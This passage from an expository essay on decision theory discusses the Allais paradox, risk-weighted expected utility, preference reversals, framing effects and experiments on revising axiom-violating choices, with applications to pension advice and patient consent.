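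There was also evidence of random errors in people's choices. In some earlier experiments, the complex lottery was the better option on average, so random errors would lower its share of choices. A researcher could mistake this for a dislike of complex lotteries. Enke and Shubatt's data on direct choices also fit random errors better than dislike.

Each explanation would lead to different advice. Suppose a man picks a simple pension over a complicated one that pays £500 a year more and is no riskier. If he misread the table, the adviser should correct him. If he wanted to avoid an hour of arithmetic, his choice might make sense for a single small bet, but £500 a year is worth an hour's work, and the adviser can do the sums for him. If he dislikes owning something he can't check, his objection should count, because having the adviser do the sums doesn't remove it.

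The adviser can summarise the complicated pension in a few lines, make sure the client understands it, and ask again. If he switches, his first choice probably came from error or from avoiding effort. If he still refuses, she should ask why, because he may distrust the summary or expect to have trouble explaining the pension to his family. Oberholzer and colleagues call the systematic effect a likely preference, but they also think it probably comes from a dislike of mental effort. Wanting to do less work while choosing is a poor guide to which pension someone wants to live on.

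### Value in the whole

Allais did not think that the people in his examples were confused. He argued that a reasonable person can care about how the outcomes of a gamble are spread, especially when one option is certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of this kind, risk-weighted expected utility, in the 2010s. For a gamble with two outcomes, its value is

u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)],

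where p is the chance of the best outcome and r is a function that shows how much weight the person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, she cares more about what she is sure to get.

Suppose that r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and that utility equals the amount in dollars. The common-ratio choices then have these values:

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
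|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,000 | 2,880 |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 | 469 | 480 |

She takes the safer option in the first pair and the riskier one in the second, without making an error. For gains, the later version of prospect theory uses the same arithmetic but interprets the weights differently. Kahneman and Tversky used them to describe how people depart from a rational standard, while Buchak argues that they can express a reasonable view about how much a possible gain should make up for a lower guaranteed minimum.

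The strongest objection is that such a person may not follow her own plans. Suppose she has a 75% chance of ending with nothing at a first stage and will otherwise choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. Based on the overall chances, she plans to take the gamble (480 against 469), but if she reaches the second stage, she prefers the sure $3,000 (3,000 against 2,880). She might pay beforehand to stop herself from switching. Defenders reply that she can foresee this and choose a plan she will keep. Critics think a good theory of choice shouldn't create the problem.

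Fairness gives a simpler case for judging the whole. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair lottery can be better than any of its outcomes. A mother with one concert ticket might be indifferent about which of her two children gets it, but strongly prefer tossing a coin to handing it to one of them. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes must be as good as either, and no better.

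One way to defend expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Anna gets the ticket after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Anna gets the ticket because I picked her". This also works for Allais's choices, if winning nothing after refusing a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing. But it gives the interviewer little help, because each outcome's description now includes the lottery it came from, so she can no longer ask about the outcome on its own.

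A person's judgment of a whole option is more convincing when she can name a feature that her simple answers left out. The parent who refuses a job with night shifts and a long commute can point to the lost hours with a child, and would presumably refuse other jobs that took the same hours. If a patient refuses an operation only when the surgeon lists its risks in a particular layout, the refusal is more likely due to the layout than to the operation itself.

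### Preferences that form during the question

The third view is that neither answer reports a preference the person already had. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, the psychologists Slovic and Lichtenstein, who discovered preference reversals, attributed them to how people process information. People price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it, but they have no such starting point when they choose between bets. The two procedures can therefore lead to opposite rankings even if people make no mistake in either.

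Wording alone can have the same effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose a response to a disease expected to kill 600. Most chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When another group read the same options in terms of deaths, most chose the gamble over the certain death of 400. An interviewer who asks only one version will get a clear majority and may mistake it for a settled attitude.

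If people build their answers this way, it makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting answers is true. The interviewer helped create the preference by choosing the question, so she can't defend the result as just a measurement. She has to show that the person had the relevant facts, considered more than one way of seeing the problem, and had time to think.

That view fits some questions better than others. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people have well-developed values on familiar matters but have to work out their views on unfamiliar ones from more basic values. Someone who has commuted for 20 years knows what an extra hour on the train is like, but may never have thought about a 3% risk of nerve damage. Some answers on unfamiliar matters are also stable, such as those for the clear cases in Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study. Shubatt and Yang's model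 can produce conflicting prices from a single set of preferences, so a reversal does not prove that no preference existed.

### Letting people resolve the conflict

The last view leaves the decision to the person answering. The interviewer shows her the simple answers, the complex one and the rule that makes them inconsistent. She can then change the complex answer, change a simple one, reject the rule, or keep everything as it is. Savage went through this process on his own when he rewrote Allais's choices as a table and changed his mind.

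In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave a small group of students Allais's choices and showed each of them a written argument for the position they had rejected. Most of the students who had violated the independence axiom still did so afterwards. The choices were imaginary, but economists who repeated the design almost half a century later also found that violations persisted after people read the argument for the axiom.

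*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) found more support for the axioms. The researchers first asked people which general rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with real incentives to answer honestly. Of the participants, 60% endorsed all six standard axioms. The researchers also offered control rules to check whether people would accept anything that looked like a principle, and about 65% endorsed none of these. People then chose between lotteries and could reconsider if a choice broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their lottery choices to fit the rule.

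The order of events may help to explain the different results. Slovic and Tversky's students had made a choice before they read the argument against it, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had endorsed the rule before they discovered that they had broken it. People like to look consistent, and the easiest way to look consistent in each experiment was to stick with what they had said first.

Economists have also shown nearly 600 university students inconsistencies in their choices about imaginary retirement investments, after breaking each conflict into small steps. When the students reconsidered, their choices became more consistent with almost all the axioms of expected utility. The exception involved regret, one of the considerations Allais's defenders appeal to.

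*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes how researchers usually interpret such experiments. They infer that people who revise a choice after learning that it breaks an axiom regard the original choice as irrational, and that people who keep it regard the violation as rational. The paper also notes that researchers have relied on some form of education or "preaching". A participant might revise to please the experimenter, or persist because she didn't follow the explanation.

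Random error makes revision rates even harder to interpret. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option in both halves of a common-ratio problem but errs 15% of the time on each question. About 13% will show the Allais pattern by accident. If the experimenter asks those people both questions again, 74.5% (0.85² + 0.15²) will give a consistent pair of answers and seem to have corrected themselves, although nobody has told them about the axiom. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that answers the questions again without seeing the conflict, and only the difference between the groups can count as an effect of seeing it.

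An interviewer can apply the same precautions to one person. She should repeat the questions before pointing out a conflict, since this may clear up ordinary slips. She should then give the best case for each answer and make it as easy to reject the rule as to change a choice. A few days later, she can ask again in a different layout. If the patient still refuses the operation and can explain what her answers about single outcomes left out, the interviewer has good reason to accept the refusal. If the patient's answer changes with each layout, she hasn't yet made up her mind, and the interviewer should tell the surgeon so instead of picking an answer for her.
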